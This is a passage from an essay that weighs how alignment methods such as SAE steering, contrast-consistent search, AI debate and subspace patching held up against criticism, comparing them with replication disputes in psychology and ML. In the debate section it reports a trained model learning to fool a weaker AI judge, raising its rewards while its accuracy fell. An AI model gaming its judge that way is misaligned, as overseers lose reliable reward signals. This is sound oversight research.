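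Jørgensen and Hansen also took more care to test their method on fresh cases. They tuned it on one layer and seven forums, then tried it on another layer and four more forums and got similar results. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they chose concepts that the SAE was likely to handle well, whereas the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts. Asking the model also worked better with the new, simpler labels. Their complaint that AxBench used the same steering strength for every feature looks mistaken, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

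The complaint was therefore fair, and SAEs are better at steering than AxBench first showed, but nobody has shown that they are better than prompting the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a kind of controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than in products. The rebuttals so far offer little to anyone who wants to use SAEs to control a deployed model.

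### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find out what a model believes without using any labelled answers. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's internal activity and gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

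[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that little inside a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can fit the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then always be zero. Tuning can't remove this problem, because it follows from the formula. The proof doesn't show that a real probe would learn such a property, so they also ran experiments.

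Researchers asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was actually positive or negative.

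A defender could have called these prompts artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues admitted that real data were unlikely to contain anything like the banana. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, accepted the problem and changed the method. They sort the pairs into groups with similar internal activity, such as the banana pairs and the shed pairs, and remove the average difference between "positive" and "negative" prompts within each group. This should remove the distraction and leave the truth. With the model Mistral-7B, the results were:

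| | Original CCS | Modified CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Different wording of the task: plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Different wording of the task: "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Here the critics had identified the fault, and the repair was designed to fix it. It also helped with other models. But most of the tests used the critics' own set-ups, so they show that the repair works on the problem it was built for. Laurito and colleagues also applied the repair to a rival method, which looks for the direction in which the pairs differ most and doesn't use the idea that probabilities should add up. With random words, the rival's score rose from 0.51 to 0.81, higher than that of CCS. With Alice, it hardly changed, at 0.69, and CCS did better. The gains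 are therefore weak evidence for the central idea of CCS, that consistency is what identifies knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that later methods would cope with distractions like the banana but would still confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters it simulates. The first half came true. The Alice results gave less support to the second half, although Farquhar and colleagues had noted that their probes might only be checking whether her opinion matched the answer. On the professor prompts, the modified method was as sensitive to wording as before, and Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge. They also found that Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than the critics had reported, and they could not reproduce another of the critics' experiments on any of three models. Part of the criticism may therefore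 depend on the model tested.

Work on CCS has continued, with *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasting it as a standard problem in linear algebra and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) building new measures on it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives defenders of truth probes in general a better excuse than poor tuning. A probe trained only on cases where the model gives the answer it was told to give can't tell the truth from the prescribed answer. It may then fail on other cases even though a different linear probe could have recovered the truth. A defender can test this excuse by training a new probe on cases where the true and prescribed answers differ.

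## How often has that reply proved right outside alignment?

The defenders of PPO and of steering with SAEs were both partly right that earlier experiments had tested their methods unfairly. But a few disputes can't show how often this reply is right. Psychologists have tested it more systematically, because many well-known findings didn't hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, and the original researchers often blamed the way the experiments were repeated. Machine learning researchers have mostly tested it by re-running comparisons between new methods and older ones.

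### Ego depletion

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control works like a limited resource, so people who have just used it have less left for the next task. They called this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control and another does an easier version, then both do the same second task.

A 2010 analysis of the published experiments found an effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the rested group would outscore a random person from the depleted group about 67% of the time. When a later analysis corrected for bias in small studies, the effect almost disappeared.

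In 2016 Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published a test in which 23 laboratories followed one protocol with 2,141 people. The measured effect was *d* = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect.

In the first task, participants looked for the letter "e" in words and had to follow rules about when to respond. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the protocol left out an opening stage in which people get used to responding to every "e", so participants had "nothing to override". Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, had some sympathy with this, but replied that people under time pressure still have to stop themselves responding to any "e" they see, and that an earlier study had also skipped the opening stage.

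Baumeister and Vohs had named a fixable fault, and Vohs went on to lead a new test. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues recruited 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. In 20 laboratories, everyone first crossed out every "e" on a page, which supplied the missing stage. The groups then got different instructions for a second page, after which the experimenters measured how long people kept trying to solve unsolvable puzzles. The other 16 laboratories used a writing task followed by questions that required careful estimation. The lead authors did not see the data until other people had finished the main analysis.

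| Test | Laboratories | People analysed | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 test | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2021 test, planned analysis | 36 | 2,463 | 0.06 |
| 2021 test, nobody excluded | 36 | 3,531 | 0.08 |
| Different pair of tasks | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

The effect in the planned analysis was not statistically significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.30, roughly what the team had expected. But the rules set in advance had excluded 30% of participants, and the small effect became significant when everyone was included. An unplanned analysis also suggested a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue.

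The last row comes from *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which repeated an experiment that had found a medium-sized effect with other tasks. Excluding people who might have answered at random raised its estimate of the effect to 0.16. By contrast, Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, tried to maximise the chance of finding the effect, using one of the most popular depletion tasks, and did not find it.

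Ego depletion may therefore exist in a very weak form. At *d* = 0.10, a rested person would outperform a depleted one 53% of the time. The objection to the 2016 task may have been correct, but fixing the task did not produce an effect close to the original size. The argument continued, and Englert and Bertrams (2021) responded to the new test with *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*.

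### Do different people and places explain the failures?

Defenders of a psychological finding often say that it holds only for certain people or in certain settings. If so, repeating the experiment in many places should produce the effect in some and not in others. *Many Labs 2* (2018) tried this with 28 published findings, using 125 samples totalling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested in about half of the samples.

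Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated, and the median *d* fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Eleven effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain. Most of these were among the largest effects, and only one was near zero overall. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or with the order of the tasks.

This is good evidence against the idea that most of the failed findings held somewhere else. It doesn't rule out a fault in the protocol, because such a fault would have affected every sample tested for a given finding.

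### What happened when experts fixed the protocol?

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) directly tested complaints about protocols. An earlier project had tried to repeat 100 psychology studies. In 11 cases, the original researchers had raised concerns about the design before anyone collected data, much like the observers at Sobral, and the final version did not resolve them. Only one of those 11 repeats had succeeded.

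Ebersole and colleagues found enough laboratories to rerun ten of these studies, with 13,955 people at 59 sites. They ran each study with the old protocol and with a version revised after review by experts, often the original authors. Some revisions changed who took part, for example by replacing online workers with students at elite universities. Others changed the materials. One team worried that participants knew too little about affirmative action to follow the scenarios, so the revised version began with a video about it.

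The sizes below are correlations, *r*, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum.

| | Original | Old protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten studies | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Willingness to make up after a conflict | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Offers to happy and angry negotiators | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Hidden and stated racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

Two of the ten revised protocols gave a statistically significant result, compared with none of the old ones. If the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about nine should have done so. On average, the revisions raised *r* by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis.

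The study of conflict is the best example in psychology of an effect that partly returned once a named fault was fixed. Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler had originally found that people are more willing to reconcile once their psychological needs have been met. The old protocol asked participants to imagine a conflict over an employee who took two weeks off for a honeymoon. The revised one used a student whose roommate tells them to move out, which pilot testing suggested would be easier to relate to. With more than 1,300 people on each version, *r* rose from 0.02 to 0.09, a third of the size Shnabel and Nadler had found.

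Even this improvement could be luck. Its *p*-value was 0.012, but if none of the revisions matters, the chance of at least one result that extreme in ten comparisons is about 11%. The revision to the study of racial attitudes also made a significant difference, but in the wrong direction. The apparent gain for the negotiation study could easily be chance, because only 119 people did the revised version.

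Other researchers were no better at telling which complaints would matter. In a betting market with 31 traders, the average estimated chance of success was 29% for the old protocols and 30% for the revised ones, and the prices hardly correlated with the results.

### When older methods got a second run

In machine learning, complaints about tuning have often turned out to be right, but they have usually favoured the older method. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, with two newer ones. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner, in some cases over thousands of trials. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of text, where lower means better prediction of the next word.

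| | Best score published earlier | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 62.4 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved every design, but the LSTM gained most and went from last to first. It also came first on a second collection, and the three designs were close on a third. Melis and colleagues suspected that the highway network had received more tuning when it was new, which they thought nearly unavoidable when people develop a method. In 2018, Mario Lucic and colleagues re-ran generative adversarial networks, which make images. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues re-ran methods for metric learning, which trains a model to judge how similar two things are. In both fields, well-tuned older methods matched or came close to newer ones.

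The same thing has happened recently with LoRA, the low-compute form of further training that was one of the methods compared in AxBench. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. Lee and colleagues then tuned nine of the improved versions and the original on four kinds of task. Some of the nine had been reported to bring very large gains, but after tuning, the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of each other. In one comparison, the best learning rate for the original was ten times the best rate for one of its rivals, so any single rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

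Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a similar problem with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimizers had commonly claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. But tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. None of the ten alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and on models with 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

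### A repair that did restore an effect

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) then defended the newer optimizers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspected that the advantage shrank because researchers were choosing the wrong settings for large models, which took too much compute to tune individually. They tuned AdamW and three newer optimizers on a model with 190 million parameters, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and one other setting for bigger models.

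With these rules, all three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished without them. When Qiu and colleagues gave Muon, one of the newer optimizers, a rule that works well for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size. Doubling or halving the settings for the larger models did not improve any of the four optimizers, so the comparison seems to have been fair to AdamW.

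This is stronger evidence than anything in the psychology projects, because Qiu and colleagues could make the effect disappear and return by changing the suspected fault. It doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues made the same mistake, and both results could be correct. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers at several model sizes and extrapolated the trends. They also measured the 1.1 advantage with eight times the usual amount of training text for a model of that size, whereas Qiu and colleagues appear to have used about the usual amount.

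### What starting figure does this support?

*Many Labs 5* comes closest to a count, with repairs clearly improving the result in one of ten cases. Adding ego depletion makes it one in eleven, and no repair clearly restored the effect to its original size. With so few cases, the true rate could be below 1% or as high as about 40%. The count also doesn't measure how often the set-up was faulty, because an experiment can be faulty and also test for an effect that doesn't exist. In the probe example, the comparable figure is the 0.29 probability of the central claim after the failure, not the 0.4 probability that the set-up was faulty.

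When a new alignment method has lost to a baseline, a chance of perhaps one in five that the reply is right seems a reasonable starting estimate. It is higher than the psychology figure because training settings can matter so much, but it is a guess, since nobody has counted the cases in machine learning. The re-runs described above would give a much higher figure for older methods, and the dispute over PPO, which is older than DPO, fits this pattern. A complaint about tuning is therefore more believable when the people who ran the losing method were promoting a different one. This can support a new method that lost in its critics' tests, but it can also cast doubt on a new method's first reported success, because its inventors may have neglected the baseline.

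None of these cases was chosen at random. Researchers tend to re-run comparisons they already doubt, and a re-run that confirms a new method's advantage attracts less attention. The *Many Labs 5* studies were chosen because their authors had complained, which should have favoured the reply if the complaints were sound. But Ebersole and colleagues note that this choice may also have selected unusually unreliable effects, which no revision could have rescued.

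Researchers can also repeat a computer experiment much more exactly than a psychology experiment, which always involves new people at a later time. But when Melis and colleagues retrained a model with the same code and the same random starting point, its score varied almost as much as with a new starting point, because the computer did not always add numbers in the same order. They trusted only perplexity gaps of about 1.0 or more, and the LSTM's lead in the table is larger than that.

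If critics run a method with its inventors' own code, model and settings and it fails, the inventors can blame little except chance. They have a better case if the critics used a new model but kept the old settings.

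## Have defended alignment methods gone on to predict anything new?

When defenders blame a failure on the set-up, they imply that the method will work once somebody fixes the fault, which other people can test. Three alignment disputes have enough of a record to start checking such predictions. They concern debate with human judges, SAEs on practical tasks, and a technique for finding which part of a network's activity carries a piece of information. For each, we need to know what went wrong, how defenders explained it, what their explanation predicted, who tested the prediction and what they found.

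### Debate with human judges

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, quoting short passages as evidence. Judges had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not.

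Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more turns, because their writers had worked independently and could not point out flaws in each other's arguments. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where new writers replied to the original arguments and judges had up to five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% with only the story and the quotations. The difference was not significant, but the predicted gain did not appear. Weak arguments could also have explained the result, but two people rated a sample of them and gave an average score above 7 out of 10.

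Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the design much more. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and extend the debate, but saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

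Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why the earlier experiments might have failed: the debates were too short, judges could not ask questions, and judges could skim the story instead of relying on the debaters. Later experiments tested all three.

- **Length.** Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between one round and three.
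- **Questions.** Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.
- **Hidden text.** Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges nine tasks. On the three where only the debaters could see an article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than when answering alone. On the other six, debate brought little or no clear benefit.

So the first two explanations did badly and the third did well. The third also supports debate the least, because it suggests that debaters mainly help by passing on evidence. Judges who could read the article did better than judges who read a debate about it. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were also more accurate when debaters could only quote from the story than when they could quote and argue. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people.

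Michael and colleagues also predicted, more boldly, that more skilled debaters would make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants would make them less accurate. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people had already had both effects, and they reasoned that a better honest debater would miss less evidence, while a better dishonest consultant would hide more. Khan and colleagues tested the prediction by having AI debaters write several versions of each argument and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. If skill had helped liars more than honest debaters, more persuasive debaters would have made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found the same trend for debate, but it was weaker.

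These are the main results with human judges:

| Experiment | What only the debaters had | Right after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | More time with the story | 72.2% | 74.8% with story and quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | 78% | 80% after consultancy |
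| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% after consultancy, 60% with no help |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Research sources | 70.1% | 60.0% after consultancy, 63.2% before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | No extra text | 57.6% | 48.8% after consultancy, 41.3% before the debate |

Consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. A fairer comparison gives the judge one consultant for each answer, so the judge hears both sides but neither replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison with AI judges. On easy questions, the judges scored 82.5% with debate, 82.2% with two consultants and 73.5% with one. On hard questions, they scored 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's lead over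 a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from the debaters answering each other.

### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

People overseeing very capable AI systems will need help with reasoning they can't follow, as well as with documents they haven't read. Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 study situations closer to this one.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy slightly lowered it. However, the debaters had research sources to cite.

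Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave their debaters no privileged text. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, but the judges ended only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing. They also started behind the consultancy group, so although they improved by about sixteen points, they finished about nine points ahead of it. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance.

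*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a reason for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one AI system proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference for the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues worked out this condition from the same five pairings, so it accommodates those results and did not predict them, but anyone can now use it to predict whether debate will help a new pairing.

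An older worry is that judges may believe whatever they want to hear. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, bad logic, extra length or an early framing of the case to sway the judge. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also did not compare debate with another way of supervising AI, which might be just as easy to manipulate.

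All of these experiments except the self-play study used debaters that had not been specifically trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues had said in 2024 that training was the real test, and that they hoped it would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that test on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right, either alone or against a critic. Alone, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The judge held steady instead of improving, so the hope from 2024 was only partly fulfilled. The 2024 paper had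 also suggested that extra rounds of debate might become useful with training, and in the new experiments an extra round did make up for a weaker judge.

These gains depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct. Khan and colleagues had already used a limit for the same reason, so this one was not invented to rescue the theory. But the early runs still count against debate's central claim, at least for AI judges that favour long answers.

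### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when those requests differed from the training examples. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They ran 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and also tried scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activity directly. Combining SAEs with other methods brought no consistent gain either. Hostile testing is an unlikely explanation, because the team wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win.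 Promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good baseline.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. They argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody has named yet, whereas probing and steering start with a known concept. Examples of such unnamed concepts include what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents internally after writing the first line of a poem.

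This reply fits the programme, since SAEs have always been a way to find features without labels. It also explains the failures, because an SAE's copy of a model's activity can't contain more information than the original, which a probe can use directly. If the reply is right, SAEs should beat other methods tuned with equal care when the researcher doesn't know the answer in advance.

Peng and colleagues' main examples of success were already known when they drew this distinction, and Movva had led the work on headlines, so those examples are accommodations rather than predictions. Contrary evidence was also available. Kantamneni and colleagues had used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, where the aim is to find a problem nobody has named. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple baselines did about as well. Finding misleading correlations is one of the uses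 Peng and colleagues recommend.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features to test how many they would find. According to the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This weakens the hope that SAEs will give a full list of what a model represents. It is less of a problem for Peng and colleagues, who need only some useful discoveries. But if an auditor uses an SAE to look for an unknown flaw and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no such flaw.

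### The interpretability illusion

To find where a network holds some information, researchers can run it on two inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. In subspace patching, they copy only the part along one or a few chosen directions. If the output changes to match the input the activity was copied from, they conclude that those directions carry the information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this conclusion can be an illusion. For example, suppose a tiny network turns an input *x* into three numbers, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*, and outputs 2*b* + *c*. The output doesn't use *a*, and *b* is always 0, so *x* affects the output only through *c*.

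| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row shows a patch along the direction in which *a* and *b* increase together. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output becomes 5, exactly as it would if the direction carried the input, but the patch produces this result by activating a route that the network never uses.

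Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models on two tasks, working out who received something and recalling facts. Their account also offered an explanation for the older puzzle of why researchers can sometimes edit a fact successfully at a layer where it doesn't seem to be stored. They did not reject patching altogether, and showed a case where it found the right place.

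In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, who later led the AxBench study of steering, and colleagues argued that the critics' definition of an illusion was too broad, because it could include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated their patches.

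The complaint about training implies a prediction about real networks, unlike the objection about the definition, which is a matter of logic. If poor training caused the illusions, directions found with better training and more varied examples should more often pass a check that patches only the part of a direction that can affect later layers. In the example, this leaves only *b*, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer changes anything, while a patch along *c* would still work.

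The two objections interfere with each other, because someone who thinks the definition is too broad need not accept that failing the check makes an explanation bad. The two sides would first have to agree on some other sign of a good explanation, such as correctly predicting what the model does when researchers patch it on a new kind of input. They do not appear to have agreed on one, so the exchange improved people's understanding of the method but did not show who was right about how often it gives misleading results.

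### Which rebuttals survived by claiming less?

In Lakatos's sense, a theory has more content the more possible results it rules out. The claim that debate helps judges with hard questions could have failed on any of the nine tasks Kenton and colleagues tried in 2024, but only three of those tasks could have counted against the claim that it helps judges who can't see the evidence. This narrower claim is more likely to be true but less useful to someone who has to check an AI system's reasoning. Carro and colleagues' result matters because it restores some of the content lost by narrowing the claim.

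The defence of SAEs gave up more. Researchers had hoped that SAE features would help them detect and control what a model does, and results on steering have since improved. But a defender who now claims only that SAEs are useful for discovery can no longer be proved wrong by results on detection or control. Narrowing the claim this way would be worthwhile if SAEs then outperformed other methods at discovery in a fair comparison. Elasky and colleagues also narrowed the claim for debate, but their condition identifies in advance the pairings where debate should fail, so the narrower claim is easy to test.

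A defender of patching could retreat in this way by claiming only that a successful patch shows how to change a model's behaviour, though Wu's group did not. The toy network would then not be a counterexample, since the patch did change its output. But the patch would not reveal anything about how the network normally works, which is what researchers wanted to learn from patching.

| | Debate | SAEs | Subspace patching |
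|---|---|---|---|
| Negative result | Arguments did not help people answer reading questions | Linear probes did as well or better | A patch can work by a route the network doesn't use |
| Rebuttal | Too few turns, weak debaters, or judges who could see the text | SAEs are for finding unknown concepts | The definition is too broad and the training was poor |
| New prediction | More turns and better debaters should help | SAEs should win at discovery | Better training should remove the illusion |
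| Who tested it | Parrish, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, in part | No test that both sides accepted |
| Outcome | More turns mostly did not help; better debaters did, with AI judges | No clear win | Undecided |
| Verdict | Progressive, but only modestly | Not yet progressive; record too short | No verdict; record too short |

The verdict on debate rests on the prediction about better debaters and on the training experiment, both of which used AI judges. There is still too little evidence for a verdict on human judges from whom nothing is hidden, since it comes mainly from one experiment in which people scored 57.6%. The most useful next step would be to repeat that experiment with trained debaters and include a group of judges who hear from two consultants.

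The discovery defence of SAEs is ad hoc₂ because no test has yet confirmed its prediction. Its supporters could test the prediction by hiding several flaws in a model and having one team search for them with SAEs and another with the best alternative, without telling either team what the flaws are.

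## Can the test tell in time which agendas to give up?

The record in two of those three disputes is too short for a verdict, but the researchers still have to decide what to work on next year. Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos's test could not help with such decisions, however long the record became.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend argued that the test fails on both a strict and a lenient reading. On the strict reading, scientists should leave a degenerating programme and funders should stop paying for it. But some programmes recover after a bad period, so a strict rule would end research that might later have been excellent. Lakatos had made the same criticism of Popper's rules, arguing that they would have condemned some of the best science. On the lenient reading, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme for as long as they like, so the test forbids nothing. The Stanford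 Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

Lakatos chose the lenient reading. He said that a philosopher of science can appraise a programme but should not advise scientists or funding agencies what to do about it. He did require members of a degenerating programme to admit its failures, such as making no new predictions or having its predictions refuted. So the group that blamed the labels, then the number of examples, then the layer could keep working on its probe, but it could not leave those three excuses out of its next grant application. Lakatos offers no help to whoever reads the application in deciding what to do about them.

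Lakatos promised to demolish Feyerabend's argument but died in 1974 without publishing a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports no trace of one in his letters, although Feyerabend had been sending him drafts for six years. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the entry, attempted an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976, but the entry still calls the dilemma an open problem.

Advising a whole field instead of one scientist removes part of the dilemma, because a field can divide its people between agendas. Suppose ten teams can choose between two agendas, and at most one is right. The first has a good record and a 60% chance of being right, while the second is degenerating and has a 10% chance. Each team that works on the right agenda has a 30% chance of solving the problem.

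| Teams on the better agenda | Teams on the degenerating one | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 58% |
| 0 | 10 | 10% |

With these invented figures, most teams should leave the degenerating agenda and a few should stay. This advice is usable and lets the programme continue, but it depends on probabilities that Lakatos's test doesn't supply.

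### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue the one now making the fastest progress. Galileo's mechanics at first explained much less than Aristotle's physics, but it was gaining quickly, so a scientist of the time could have relied on the older theory while working on the newer one without contradiction.

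The same distinction applies to a probe that loses to its baseline. A company that needs a lie detector this month should use the baseline, but a researcher can still have good reason to study the probe. If the company and the researcher disagree about the probe, they may only be answering different questions, namely which method to use now and which to study.

Laudan's rule protects young agendas that are improving fast. It protects old programmes that have slowed down much less, because they do badly on both counts. Feyerabend was worried about exactly these programmes.

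### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

In 1974 Peter Urbach applied the test to research on intelligence, with Lakatos's help. Hereditarians attributed differences in average IQ between groups mainly to genes, while environmentalists attributed them to the conditions in which people grow up. Urbach concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

In 1987 James Flynn reported that average IQ scores in 14 countries had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. Genes could not explain the rise, because the people with higher scores were the children and grandchildren of those with lower ones. The Flynn effect, as it is now called, showed that the environment can produce very large differences between groups, though it does not show what causes every other difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the discovery put the supposedly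 degenerating programme in the lead.

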